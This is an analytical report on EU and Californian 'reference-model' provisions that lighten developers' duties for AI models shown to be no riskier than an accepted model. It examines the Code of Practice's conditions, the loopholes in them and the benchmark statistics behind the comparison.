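# Reference-model provisions: lighter duties for AI models no riskier than an accepted one

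## What reference-model provisions do and where they appear

A reference-model provision reduces a developer's duties for an AI model shown to be no riskier than another specified model, called the reference model. The main example in force is the "similarly safe or safer model" concept in the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary rule book published in July 2025. The main example that never took effect is the "limited duty exemption" in early versions of SB 1047, a 2024 California bill.

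Suppose a developer trains a large, a medium and a small model together and plans to release all three. To assess the large one fully, the developer's staff test whether it could help someone make a biological weapon or break into computer systems, outside evaluators run their own tests, and the developer reports the results to the regulator. The other two models have the same safeguards and do worse on every test, so the developer wants to know how much of this work it must repeat for them.

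In *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk on the new rules, Campos (2025), who founded the risk-management organisation SaferAI, gave almost exactly this case as the purpose of the EU provision, with Anthropic's Opus, Sonnet and Haiku as the three models. Campos said that a developer that could demonstrate the safety of Opus and applied similar safeguards to Sonnet and Haiku would have very few specific things left to do for the two smaller models. That reading is somewhat generous, because the exemptions in the Code's Safety and Security chapter (copied online in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*) mainly concern outside evaluators, regular updates and publication, and most other duties still apply.

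### The four working parts

Any provision of this kind has to settle four things: the reference, the comparison, the relief and the check on the claim.

The reference is the model, or class of models, with which a developer may compare a new one. In the example, it is the large model, which the developer has just assessed and knows in detail. A rule can also allow comparison with older models, other companies' models, or models that no regulator has reviewed. The further a rule goes in that direction, the less the developer is likely to know about the reference.

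The developer has to show that the new model is no riskier than the accepted one. Nobody can measure a model's risk directly, so a rule has to name stand-ins for it, such as test scores, matching safeguards or the absence of any known difference that would matter. The rule also has to set how much worse the new model may look before the claim fails, because two runs of the same test on the same model often give slightly different scores.

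The relief is the set of duties that a provision removes, which can range from a single report to nearly every duty. SB 1047's exemption would have removed most of the bill's duties, while the Code's provision removes a few.

The check on the claim covers who decides whether the comparison holds, what evidence they see, and what happens if the claim turns out to be wrong. In both texts, the developer decides this itself. Under the Code, it must justify its decision in its Model Report, the safety and security report it gives to the AI Office (the European Commission body that supervises general-purpose models).

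The more duties a provision lifts from a developer, the more it matters how good the tests are and whether anyone outside the company reviews the results. A loose comparison does little harm if the relief is small.

### The European rule book

The Code is meant to help companies comply with a binding law, the EU AI Act. The Act places its heaviest duties for general-purpose models (models that can do many different tasks) on those with systemic risk. *Code of Practice* (Zacherl, 2025), an unofficial edition by one of the experts who led the drafting, prints the Act's definition of systemic risk beside the Code's text. The definition already involves a comparison with other models, because a systemic risk must be specific to capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. The risk must also have a significant impact on the EU market and be able to spread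 at scale.

Signatories (developers that have signed the Code and use it to show compliance) must always assess four such risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of human control over a model; large-scale cyber-attacks; and harmful manipulation of people. They assess each risk separately, so a model may qualify as "similarly safe or safer" for cyber-attacks but not for manipulation.

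Under the Act, as summarised by CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, the developer of a systemic-risk model must evaluate the model, assess and mitigate the systemic risks, track and report serious incidents, and keep the model secure both digitally and physically. These duties usually apply to a model because of the amount of compute used to train it. Under Article 51, quoted in *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025), a model is presumed to have high-impact capabilities once its training has used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps of a computer. Campos puts that at about the scale of GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model. A developer can contest the presumption.

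The Act largely leaves open how a developer should carry out these duties, and the Code fills that gap. Independent experts drafted the Code, and the Commission published it on 10 July 2025. The Commission and the AI Board, a body of member-state representatives, have since confirmed that it is an adequate way to demonstrate compliance. Signing is voluntary. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that companies may use other appropriate methods. A company that does not sign still has the same duties under the Act, but it cannot rely on the Code's "similarly safe or safer" clause.

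Accounts differ on how much protection signing the Code gives. CSET describes a "presumption of conformity", under which regulators assume that a company following the Code complies with the Act. The Code's own statement of objectives, as reproduced by Zacherl, says more cautiously that adherence "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance". The Code's wording deserves more weight. A developer could follow the reference-model provision exactly, and the AI Office could still find that the developer had not complied with the Act.

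The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI has signed only the Safety and Security chapter, which contains the reference-model provision. Meta, which announced in 2025 that it would not sign, is not on the list. Neither are DeepSeek and Alibaba, two Chinese developers whose models anyone can download.

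The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but models already on the market by then have two more years to comply. Enforcement began on 2 August 2026. According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the AI Office can now request information and access to a model, require mitigations, have a model withdrawn, and impose fines of up to 3% of global annual turnover. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with additional questions for developers of systemic-risk models.

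### The Californian bill

State senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. Early versions put safety duties on developers of "covered models", meaning models above a certain size or level of ability. They exempted a model from most of those duties if its developer judged that it lacked hazardous capabilities, the bill's term for abilities that make it significantly easier to create or use mass-casualty weapons or to cause comparably severe harm. One way to reach that judgement was to compare the model with another. Amendments removed the exemption before the veto, so no developer ever used it.

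### What a comparison measures

Comparing the risk of two models means comparing several properties that can vary independently. *Bench-2-CoP* (2025) separates capabilities, what a model can do, from propensities, what it is likely to do in certain situations. Writing working attack code is a capability, and a tendency to deceive users is a propensity. A small model may be less capable than a larger one in the same family but comply more readily with harmful requests, so a developer who compares only capabilities could wrongly rank it as the less risky of the two.

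A model evaluation is a test or study that developers use to assess such properties. The Code's examples include red-teaming, in which testers attack the model to make it misbehave, and human uplift studies, which measure how much better people do at a task with the model's help than without it. A benchmark is a simpler evaluation with a fixed set of tasks and a fixed scoring method, so a developer can run any two models on it and compare their scores. Because benchmarks are inexpensive, they are a natural choice for a reference-model provision.

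*The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (Mougan, Morlock et al., 2026) discusses three tests of whether a model can find and exploit software vulnerabilities. One of them, HonestCyberEval, gives the model the exact code segments that contain a planted flaw. It is inexpensive to run but not very realistic. A model that fails it is unlikely to succeed under real conditions, but passing is only weak evidence of danger. BountyBench and CyberGym are more realistic but more expensive. For the small model in the example, a clear failure on HonestCyberEval might make further testing unnecessary. If the small and large models both pass, their equal scores don't show which would do more damage in practice.

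A model's risk also depends on how it is released. A model's weights, or parameters, are the numbers that training produces, and anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model. Its developer cannot recall the copies or fully monitor how people use them, and users can retrain the model to remove its safeguards. Two models with identical scores can therefore pose different risks if one is open-weight and the other runs only on its developer's servers.

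### Absolute standards and size thresholds

An absolute standard requires a developer to show that a model's risk is acceptable, regardless of how it compares with other models. Under the Code's absolute standard, signatories must define measurable tiers of risk, estimate the probability and severity of harm, allow a safety margin, and proceed with a model only if they determine that its risks are acceptable. This is hard to do well, partly because there is no agreed limit on acceptable risk; CSET notes that developers set the level themselves. A comparison only requires the developer to rank two models by risk, and an error that affects both alike, such as a test that understates every model's ability by a similar amount, may cancel out.

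The absolute standard still applies under the EU provision, so a signatory has to determine that the risks of its medium and small models are acceptable. The "similarly safe or safer" status reduces some of the work and outside scrutiny that this determination requires.

A size threshold is cruder but much easier to apply, because the developer only has to count the training compute and can usually do so before the model is finished. The count doesn't reflect what the model can do, or how far other models have advanced since lawmakers chose the number. In a statement that the Future of Life Institute reproduces, the chairs and vice-chairs responsible for the Safety and Security chapter said they had drafted it on the assumption that about 5 to 15 companies would carry the systemic-risk duties. They cited estimates that hundreds of models would pass 10^25 FLOP within a few years, and urged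 the Commission to update the threshold or add other criteria.

Campos presents the reference-model provision as one of the clauses that keep the Code focused on the frontier. It can act as a second filter after the compute threshold. The smallest of the three models in the example might fall below 10^25 FLOP, in which case the systemic-risk duties would not apply unless the Commission classified it on other grounds. The medium one might exceed the threshold and need the comparison with a reference model to qualify for lighter duties.

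### Why have one, and the basic worry

Part of the case for reference-model provisions is legal, because proportionality is a binding principle of EU law. According to Mougan and colleagues, several of whom work at the AI Office but write in a personal capacity, a measure must be suitable for its aim and its burden must not clearly outweigh its benefit. It must also be necessary, meaning that no less restrictive measure would work equally well. They discuss evaluations in general rather than reference models, but the necessity test is easy to apply to reference models too. If a regulator can learn as much about the small model from a light comparison as from a second full assessment, there is no good legal reason to require the full assessment. It is harder to establish that the regulator can learn as much, and Mougan and colleagues list the question of when two evaluations are equally effective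 among the problems that still need research.

Reference-model provisions could also avoid considerable duplicate work. One of the Code's recitals states that signatories "need not duplicate assessments that are still appropriate" to the risks in question. The Code gives at least 20 business days as an appropriate period for most evaluations, and it ordinarily requires independent outside evaluators for each systemic risk. A developer with three models and four such risks would need twelve outside evaluations, counting one per risk for each model. If the medium and small models qualify on all four risks, only the large model's four evaluations remain. Qualified evaluators may be hard to find, and the Code makes allowance for developers that search and fail. With fewer evaluations to do, evaluators could spend their time on the model most likely to be dangerous.

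The basic worry is that a mistake about the reference model can make the conclusion about the small model wrong too. Let R(L) be the true risk of the large reference model, R(S) the true risk of the small model, and A the highest acceptable risk. The developer concludes from its full assessment that R(L) ≤ A and from the comparison that R(S) ≤ R(L), so it infers that R(S) ≤ A. But if the full assessment was wrong and R(L) exceeds A, the small model may be too dangerous to release even though the comparison was flawless.

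A second full assessment might have caught the mistake, because new testers or better methods might find in the small model an ability that the first team missed in the large one. Some of the duplicate work that a reference-model provision removes would therefore have served as a second check. A developer that tested its large model carelessly, and so underestimated what it could do in biology, might release three misjudged models based on one bad evaluation. The safety margin in the original assessment can absorb small errors of this kind. For larger errors, the Code gives the developer six months after a reference loses its status to find another or do the omitted work, but this helps only after somebody has discovered the error.

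## Which models may serve as the reference in the EU Code

If a developer has misjudged the reference model, even a careful comparison with it proves little. The Code therefore restricts which models a signatory may use. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter*, set three conditions in Appendix 2.1:

1. The model went on the market before the chapter's publication on 10 July 2025. Failing that, it has been through the full risk assessment, its developer has found its systemic risks acceptable, and the AI Office has received its Model Report.
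2. The signatory has "sufficient visibility" into the model's characteristics, such as its architecture, capabilities, propensities and safeguards.
3. There are no other reasonable grounds to believe that the model's systemic risks are unacceptable.

A model that meets all three conditions is a "safe reference model" under the Code. The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (March 2025) used the term "safe originator model", which suggests that the drafters first had in mind a parent model and its descendants. The final conditions don't require the new model and the reference model to be related.

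A model must qualify as a reference separately for each systemic risk. A signatory could compare a new small model with its current flagship for cyber-attacks and with an older model for manipulation, as long as each reference meets the conditions for the risk it is used for.

Appendix 2.1 first ties the status to "a systemic risk", but its conditions refer to "the systemic risks stemming from the model", in the plural. Read literally, the conditions would stop a model from serving as a reference for cyber-attacks if there were serious doubts about its ability to manipulate people. The drafters probably meant that only doubts about the risk in question count, since there would otherwise be little point in granting the status risk by risk.

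### The developer accepts its own reference

Suppose the developer of the three-model family wants to use its large model as the reference. It must first judge that model by the Code's absolute standard, using criteria it writes itself. For each of the four risks, it defines tiers of capability, including at least one that the large model has not reached, and sets a safety margin. It then applies these criteria to its own results. If it finds the risks acceptable, it sends the AI Office a Model Report with its reasons.

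The AI Office must have received this report but need not have read or approved it, so the large model can become a reference on the day the report arrives. This suits a developer that wants to release all three models together, since an approval step could delay the two smaller ones by months. But "safe" in "safe reference model" is the developer's own conclusion, which a reader could easily mistake for the regulator's.

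Independent evaluators can influence that conclusion but cannot veto it. They will normally have tested the large model, and the developer must explain in the report whether and how their findings affected its decision. A developer that searched for qualified evaluators and found none can go ahead without them if it accounts for the additional uncertainty, so a model that no outsider has tested can still become a reference.

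A smaller problem is that Appendix 2.1 leaves open whether an interim Model Report is enough to make a model a reference. A signatory may deliver the full report up to 15 business days late if it sends an interim one first and the AI Office considers it to be acting in good faith. The interim report must give the reasons for accepting the risks, but need not include the detailed evaluation results. Waiting for the full report would be safer, because without the results the AI Office has little to check the developer's reasons against.

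### Models from before July 2025

A model that was on the EU market before 10 July 2025 can serve as a reference even if its developer has not assessed it under the Code, found its risks acceptable or reported on it to the AI Office. It only has to meet the conditions on visibility and on other grounds for doubt.

The clause covers the leading models of that summer. In the statement reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, the chairs and vice-chairs give OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as examples of the most advanced models then on the EU market. CSET's *How to Comply with the AI Act* (2025) lists several older models in the systemic-risk category, including GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Grok 3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A model can serve as a reference even if it is outside that category or no longer on sale.

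The drafters probably wanted the provision to work from the start. When the Code was published, no model had completed its assessment. Without the clause, a developer releasing a slightly smaller version of o3 that autumn would have had nothing to compare it with. Developers could have waited a long time for a reference model, because the AI Act gives them until August 2027 to bring their older models into compliance.

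However, the longer deadline applies to models released before 2 August 2025, while the clause's cutoff is 10 July. A model released in the three weeks between those dates has until 2027 to comply but cannot serve as a reference until its developer has put it through the full assessment.

The drafters may also have reasoned that these models had a track record, though that argument is stronger for some of them than for others. By July 2025, GPT-4 had been in public use for more than two years, but Claude 4 Opus for only about seven weeks.

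The clause no longer matters for frontier models, because the leading models of late 2026 are far more capable than those of mid-2025, and a new model cannot qualify if it clearly outscores its reference. A small, inexpensive model might still be comparable to o3, but its developer will often have a newer, fully assessed model that could serve as the reference just as well.

The clause could still make a difference in two cases. In the first, a signatory has not released a large model since July 2025 and so has no newer model to use as the reference. In the second, a developer wants to release a small model with lighter safeguards than its current flagship has. The small model might fail a comparison with the flagship because of its lighter safeguards, but pass one with an older, less protected model. This may be reasonable, since a weaker model can need less protection, but the developer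 may never have assessed under the Code whether the older model's safeguards were good enough.

The clause may also cover model versions developed after its date. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template from an organisation that evaluates AI models, quotes the Commission's guidelines on what counts as a new model. Under the guidelines, anything that a developer builds on the same large pre-training run (the first and longest stage of training) remains the same model, even after release. If a developer released a model in May 2025 and then spent a year training it to use tools and write software, the much stronger 2026 version would legally still be the model that went on the market in May 2025, so it might count as an older model too. The drafters can hardly have intended this. One of the Code's recitals calls for an interpretation that serves the assessment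 and mitigation of systemic risk, which gives the AI Office a good argument for limiting the clause to the model as it stood in July 2025.

### Sufficient visibility

A developer that knows little about the reference model cannot tell whether a new model differs from it in some dangerous way. The Code presumes that a signatory has sufficient visibility into any model it developed. It presumes the same for another company's model if the signatory has all the information needed for the full risk assessment of that model, "including the model parameters".

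For a full assessment, the Code gives evaluators access, where appropriate, to the model's internal activations and its chains of thought (the reasoning it writes out before answering). They also get a version with as few safeguards as possible, the relevant training data and the results of earlier evaluations. A company that uses a competitor's model through an ordinary paid service gets almost none of this. It can run benchmarks, but it usually cannot tell whether a model that refuses to help with a cyber-attack lacks the ability or has a safeguard that someone could remove. Anthropic therefore could not normally use an OpenAI model as its reference, nor could OpenAI use an Anthropic model.

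A rival's model could qualify if the rival agreed to share what it knows about the model. A developer might, for example, license the rival's parameters and documentation, or buy the company. The Code encourages signatories to cooperate and mentions agreements to share information relevant to risk assessment. Competitors have commercial reasons not to share their parameters, so such agreements are likely to be rare outside close partnerships.

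The two presumptions don't exclude other cases. A signatory could argue that it knows enough about a rival's model without having the parameters. It would then have to allow a sufficiently wide safety margin for what it doesn't know about that model, so its own model would presumably have to look clearly weaker than the rival's, not just equal to it.

Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model, so a signatory can run any test it likes on the model, look at its internal activations and retrain it to remove its safeguards. But the signatory often lacks the training data and a full account of how the developer trained and tested the model. The presumption's application depends on whether this missing information is "necessary" for a full assessment. The Code mentions reviews of training data only as one possible source of information, but a Model Report has to describe the training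 method and data at a high level. A well-documented open-weight model would probably qualify, but it is doubtful that one released with little more than its parameters would.

The first condition treats older open-weight models differently from newer ones. DeepSeek's R1 was released in January 2025, before the cut-off, so a signatory could try to use it as a reference. A DeepSeek model from 2026 would need to have completed the Code's assessment, and DeepSeek has not signed the Code. A signatory might offer to assess that model and send the AI Office a report. The Code doesn't clearly rule this out, but the signatory would have to do a full assessment of another company's model to reduce the work on its own.

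Developers could be tempted to use an older open-weight model as the reference. Open release adds to a model's risk, so a new model that scores the same but stays on its developer's servers may well look safer by comparison. But this comparison is little evidence that the open-weight model's risk was acceptable.

### No other grounds for doubt

The last condition is meant to cover whatever the other two miss. The Code gives no examples, but its rules on when to update a Model Report suggest some: serious incidents or near misses involving the model or a similar one, new tools that make the model more capable, and better evaluation methods that cast doubt on the original results. If any of these comes to light later, the model can lose its reference status.

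This condition is a backstop for newly assessed models, but it is the only condition that concerns safety for models from before July 2025. It is weak because a lack of evidence is enough to satisfy it. For example, a developer that has never tested an old model for biological risks may have no grounds to believe that those risks are unacceptable. The condition also lacks the safety margin that applies to the visibility condition.

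### The railway rule on reference systems

EU railway law has used similar comparisons since 2010. The current version is *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) No 402/2013* (2013), which the European Union Agency for Railways still presents as the applicable rule. Companies that make significant changes to the railway, such as installing a new type of signalling, must show that the risk from each hazard is acceptable. They can follow recognised technical rules, estimate the risk directly, or compare the new system with a "reference system". If the comparison succeeds, the risks it covers count as acceptable and the company doesn't have to estimate them separately.

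Under point 2.4.2 of Annex I, a reference system must be one that has proved acceptably safe in actual use and "would therefore still qualify for approval" in the country concerned. Its functions, interfaces, and operating and environmental conditions must also be similar to those of the new system.

The word "therefore" is new. The previous regulation said "and would still qualify for acceptance", which made current acceptability a separate test. The European Railway Agency's *Guide for the application of the CSM Regulation* (2022), which explains that earlier text, tells companies to check specifically whether a reference system would still be accepted, because it may use outdated technology. In the current wording, approval appears to follow from a good service record. But the regulation still ties the reference to what a national authority would approve now, so an old system doesn't qualify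 just because it is still running.

A good record is also hard to establish. In its *Guidance on the CSM RA* (2018), the Office of Rail and Road, Britain's rail regulator, asks companies to calculate the reference system's actual failure rate from the number of unsafe failures, the number of units in service and each unit's running hours. The regulator adds that service history alone is unlikely to be enough for systems that must almost never fail, so companies also need evidence of sound engineering.

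If a system runs for T hours without a failure, its failure rate could still plausibly be as high as about 3/T, at 95% confidence. Where a failure could directly kill many people, the guidance gives a design target of at most one failure per billion operating hours. To demonstrate that rate from service history, a company would need about three billion hours without a failure, or 10,000 units running day and night for 34 years. By the same formula, two years without a catastrophe from a single AI model rule out only rates above about 1.5 catastrophes a year. The public record of GPT-4 was therefore very weak evidence that its risk of causing a catastrophe was acceptable.

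The Code and the railway rule both divide the comparison up, the Code by systemic risk and the railway rule by hazard, and both leave the final decision to the company. But the Code doesn't require any record of use. A model can become a reference before any customer has used it, and an older model only has to have been on the market, however briefly. The Code's closest equivalent to "still qualify for approval" is the condition that there be no other grounds for doubt, which a model can meet if no problems have come to light, whereas the railway rule requires evidence of safety.

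The railway rule also requires an independent assessment body to examine the company's risk assessment and its results. The body may belong to the same company if it is independent and competent. The company can reject the body's conclusions but has to justify this in writing. The Code doesn't require anyone outside the team that chose the reference to review the choice before the developer relies on it, although the AI Office can question it afterwards.

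Requiring years of proven service would be impractical for AI models, which developers often replace within months. It would be easier to require that an old reference still be acceptable today. Signatories already have to write down their criteria for accepting new models, and the Code could require them to show that a reference from before July 2025 meets those criteria too.

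## The EU test for a "similarly safe or safer" model

Once a signatory has a safe reference model, it has to show that its new model is no riskier. Appendix 2.2 of the Code sets three conditions for this, which the new model must meet separately for each systemic risk:

1. The signatory doesn't reasonably foresee any materially different way in which the new model could cause the harm.
2. The new model scores no higher than the reference on relevant benchmarks, within a negligible margin of error.
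3. The signatory knows of no difference between the two models that is likely to increase the risk materially, and has no other reasonable grounds to believe that the risk is materially higher.

Words such as "materially", "reasonably" and "negligible" leave a lot to the developer's judgement. The drafters added several of them late, after trying stricter versions.

### How the test took shape

The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* of December 2024 encouraged signatories to evaluate a model in less depth if they already knew how "similar models" behaved. Two models were similar if their architecture, training, capabilities, safeguards and uses matched so closely that most AI safety researchers would expect very similar risks. A developer in doubt could ask the AI Office. Under this definition, a much weaker model would not have qualified even if it was obviously safer.

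The third draft, which the European Commission published in March 2025, had two concepts that were more detailed. One was the "safely derived model", which a developer had made directly from an assessed model, for example by fine-tuning it (training it further for a particular purpose), distilling it (training a smaller model to imitate it) or quantising it (storing its parameters less precisely to make it cheaper to run). The developer could reuse the original model's evaluation results if the derived model scored no higher on benchmarks of general capabilities and raised no new or different risk scenarios, and if the developer had made no change likely to increase its capabilities or weaken its safeguards.

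The other concept covered a model that was "similarly safe as or safer than" another, whether or not the two were related. This status removed only the duty to have outside assessors examine the model before release. The comparison was also stricter in some ways. It required benchmarks that covered the relevant capabilities and risks, allowed no margin of error, and excluded any new model with additional capabilities, modalities (types of input or output, such as images or speech) or affordances (means of acting, such as tool access).

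In a note on derived models, the drafters said they wanted to spare developers duplicate work but feared that too broad a definition of similar models could open "a big loop-hole". They asked for critical feedback.

Hugging Face's *EU AI Act* (2025), comments from the company behind a widely used platform for sharing AI models, welcomed the effort to avoid duplicate work on derived models. But the company also argued that cyber-attacks were the only one of the four mandatory risks that developers could measure in a scientifically established way. It was objecting to the choice of risks, but the same problem affects comparisons between models. If there is no good test of a model's ability to manipulate people, equal scores on a poor test don't show that two models are equally safe in that respect.

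### What the final text changed

The final Code merged the two concepts into one. The table compares their main conditions.

| | Safely derived (third draft) | Similarly safe or safer (third draft) | Similarly safe or safer (final Code) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must the new model derive from the reference? | Yes | No | No |
| Risk scenarios | None new or different | None new or different | None materially different |
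| Benchmarks | General capabilities | Relevant capabilities and risks | Relevant, state-of-the-art and light-weight |
| Tolerance | Negligible margin of error | None | Negligible margin of error, plus minor capability increases that don't materially raise the risk |
| Other differences | No change likely to increase capabilities or weaken safeguards | No additional modalities, capabilities or affordances | No known difference likely to raise the risk materially |

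Most of these changes made the test easier to pass. Suppose a new model can read images and an unrelated reference model cannot. The new model would have failed under the third draft for that reason alone, but it can pass under the final Code if reading images makes no material difference to the risk in question. The final status also applies risk by risk, whereas a safely derived model had to match the original's whole risk profile. Campos calls the result "a pretty broad ranging clause".

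The final Code is stricter in a few places. It compares models on benchmarks chosen for the particular risk, which are a better check because a model fine-tuned on virology papers might become more dangerous without improving on general tests. The draft's ban on changes to dangerous capabilities should also have caught such a model, but only if the developer foresaw the effect. The final Code also ties a safety margin directly to the comparison, and it no longer presumes that a developer knows enough about any fully open-source model to use it as a reference.

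On balance, the drafters loosened the test, partly for good reasons. Two models almost never have exactly the same capabilities, so a ban on any additional capability would have excluded nearly every unrelated model. The requirement that one model be derived from the other had also become less useful. Under the Commission's guidelines, a fine-tuned version usually isn't a new model, because it comes from the same pre-training run. A separately trained small or medium model is new and needs a comparison whether or not it descends from the large model.

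### No materially different scenario

A systemic risk scenario describes how a risk could turn into harm. In one of the cyber-attack scenarios in METR's template, an AI system discovers several powerful exploits, which become part of a worm that spreads by itself through critical systems. Signatories must develop such scenarios for every systemic risk they identify. For the comparison, the developer must also identify the new model's systemic risks, taking into account past incidents and what it knows about similar models, instead of just copying the reference model's list.

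Suppose the large model in a family only writes text, while the small one can also hold a spoken conversation. A criminal could use the small model to manipulate people by telephone, which the large model could not do by itself. The developer should probably treat this as a materially different scenario, even if the small model scores lower on every written test of persuasion. Speech would make little difference to the risk of biological weapons, so the small model could still pass the comparison for that risk.

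Openly releasing the small model could have a similar effect. If the large model runs only on the developer's servers, its assessment would not have covered what attackers can do with a downloaded copy.

Read literally, the condition excludes a model with a materially different scenario even if that scenario is less serious. There is a good argument for this seemingly harsh result. The developer relies on the reference model's assessment, which doesn't cover a route to harm that the reference model didn't have.

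The condition's weakness is that it depends on what the developer foresees. The required safety margin covers the benchmark scores and the known differences, but not the scenarios. But the Code says "reasonably foresee", so the AI Office could object if a developer missed a scenario that a competent risk team would have found.

### One version of each model

Developers often offer several versions of a model, with different tools or safeguards. The Code's glossary normally treats them together, so a model's systemic risk includes the risk from its most advanced versions, those with few or no safeguards, and those in wide use. But when a signatory compares two models, "model" means a single version of each.

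The choice of version can decide the outcome, because the easiest reference to match is a version with high scores and light safeguards. For the large model, that would be the internal version with the fewest safeguards, which evaluators use to find out what the model can do. Almost any new model would look safe beside it. But the developer will normally have judged the large model's risks acceptable with its safeguards in place, so this internal version should not qualify as a reference.

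A version sold only to vetted security companies is a harder case. The developer accepted its risks partly because few people could use it. If the small model is open to everyone, that is a known difference between the two models and could easily raise the risk.

The single-version rule also helps clarify how to treat models from before 10 July 2025 that their developers have since greatly improved. If the reference has to be a single version, the natural reading is that that version must have been on the market by that date.

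The rule has the opposite effect for the new model. If the developer later gives the small model a web browser, the result is another version, and the earlier comparison doesn't cover it.

### Scores no higher than the reference model's

The Code requires the new model's scores on "relevant at least state-of-the-art, light-weight benchmarks" to all be no higher than the reference model's. It doesn't define "light-weight", which presumably covers quick, automated tests rather than studies with human participants or weeks of expert red-teaming. METR's examples of open benchmarks include BioLP-bench, which tests how well a model understands biological laboratory protocols, and eyeballvul, which tests whether it can detect vulnerabilities in real software. METR notes that scores on such benchmarks don't clearly indicate a model's capacity for real-world harm.

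"State-of-the-art" should at least rule out tests that have become too easy. If the large and small models both score 99%, the test cannot show which is more capable. The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* gave these "saturated" benchmarks as an example of methods that were no longer state of the art. The final glossary omits this example but defines the state of the art as the forefront of research and technology, and a saturated benchmark is hardly at the forefront. A test that is too hard has the same defect, because two models that both score close to zero may still differ in ability.

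The "light-weight" benchmarks in the comparison apparently must still meet the Code's quality standards for evaluations. The Code requires signatories to run them under Measure 3.2, and the standards for that measure include large enough samples, attention to statistical power (the chance that a test detects a real difference) and a serious effort to bring out everything the model can do. The "lighter-touch" checks that signatories may run during training don't have to meet these standards.

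That last requirement matters especially here because a comparison requires equal effort on both models, whereas half-hearted testing underestimates risk in any evaluation. If the developer gave the large model good tools and many attempts but tested the small one with a simple prompt, the small model would look weaker than it is. Conversely, a developer that tests the new model with this year's tools and compares it with the reference's scores from last year might fail a model that is no more capable than the reference. The obvious remedy is to run both models again under the same conditions.

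Refusals can also distort the scores. A model that declines to answer questions about dangerous viruses is marked wrong even if it knows the answers. If the small model refuses more often than the large one, its lower score may reflect better safeguards rather than less knowledge, and an attacker who got round those safeguards would find a more capable model than the score suggested. It would be safer to compare the models' abilities with the safeguards off and compare the safeguards separately. The Code's standards allow this, since evaluators should have access to the versions with the fewest safeguards.

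### How chance affects the result

Two equally capable models rarely get the same score on a benchmark, because a benchmark is a sample of possible questions and one model may happen to do better on that sample. The question is how often chance alone decides whether a model passes.

Suppose the new model and the reference both have a true ability of 60%, meaning that each would answer 60% of all possible questions correctly. Both are tested on ten independent benchmarks with 500 questions each. For a true ability p and n questions, the standard error of a score (its typical distance from the true value) is √(p(1 − p)/n). Here that is √(0.6 × 0.4/500), or about 2.2 percentage points. The standard error of the difference between two independent scores is √2 times as large, or about 3.1 points.

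An equally capable new model has roughly a 50% chance of scoring no higher than the reference model on any one benchmark, and about a 0.1% chance (0.5¹⁰) of doing so on all ten. A rule with no margin of error would therefore fail such a model almost every time.

If the developer ignores any difference of up to 6.2 points (two standard errors), the new model has a 97.7% chance of passing each benchmark and a 79% chance of passing all ten. But a model that is truly 3.1 points better than the reference on every benchmark then has an 84% chance of passing each one and an 18% chance of passing all ten.

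The table shows how this trade-off changes with the tolerance and the size of the tests.

| Questions per benchmark | Tolerance (points) | Equally capable model passes all ten | Model 3.1 points better on each passes all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0 | 0.1% | Almost never |
| 500 | 3.1 | 18% | 0.1% |
| 500 | 6.2 | 79% | 18% |
| 2,000 | 3.1 | 79% | 0.1% |

With 500 questions, the developer has to choose between failing most equally capable models and passing a fair number of better ones. With 2,000 questions, the standard error is half as large, so a tolerance of 3.1 points passes most equally capable models and few better ones. Halving the error again would take 8,000 questions.

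The test is less reliable if the new model has improved in only one area. Suppose it equals the reference on nine benchmarks but is truly 6.2 points better on the tenth, which tests knowledge of dangerous viruses. With 500 questions and a tolerance of 6.2 points, it would still pass all ten about 41% of the time. This is more worrying than a small improvement on every benchmark, because a single dangerous ability may be enough to cause harm.

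The Code also lets the developer choose how many benchmarks to use, which affects the result. With the same tolerance, the model that is 3.1 points better on every benchmark has an 18% chance of passing all of them if there are ten, 42% if there are five and 84% if there is one. Running fewer tests therefore makes it easier for a more capable model to qualify. The requirement that the benchmarks be "relevant" limits this somewhat, since leaving out an obviously relevant test would be hard to justify.

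Developers can reduce the noise without writing new questions. The example treats the two scores as independent, but both models can answer the same 500 questions, and related models tend to get the same ones wrong. If the correlation between their answers is 0.5, the standard error of the difference falls from 3.1 to 2.2 points, as much as it would if the number of questions doubled. Asking each question several times also helps if a model's answers vary between attempts, although this doesn't make the questions more representative.

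The test works well for models that are much weaker than their reference, because chance matters much less, but it becomes unreliable as the two get closer. With 500 questions and no tolerance, a small model that is truly 10 points worse than the reference on each of the ten benchmarks would pass all of them about 99% of the time. A medium model that is 5 points worse would pass about 57% of the time.

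### What "negligible" can mean

"Negligible" could be read statistically, to mean a difference small enough to be due to chance, which is roughly how the tolerance of 6.2 points came about. But this reading rewards imprecise tests. With 100 questions per benchmark, two standard errors come to almost 14 points, so a developer could declare a much more capable model similar by testing it badly. Realistic tests are especially prone to this because each task is expensive to create and run, so these tests tend to have few tasks. On a set of 40 long hacking challenges, two standard errors would be about 22 points.

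Another, more practical reading is that a difference is negligible if it is too small to matter for the risk, whatever the size of the test. A developer might set the limit at one point. With 500 questions per benchmark, an equally capable model would then pass all ten benchmarks only about 1% of the time. Raising this to 79% would require about 19,000 questions per benchmark.

The practical reading is closer to the Code's wording, which lets signatories disregard a "negligible margin of error". The margin itself therefore has to be negligible, and 14 points is not. Under this reading, a developer with small, noisy tests would have to improve them or use the provision only for models clearly weaker than their reference.

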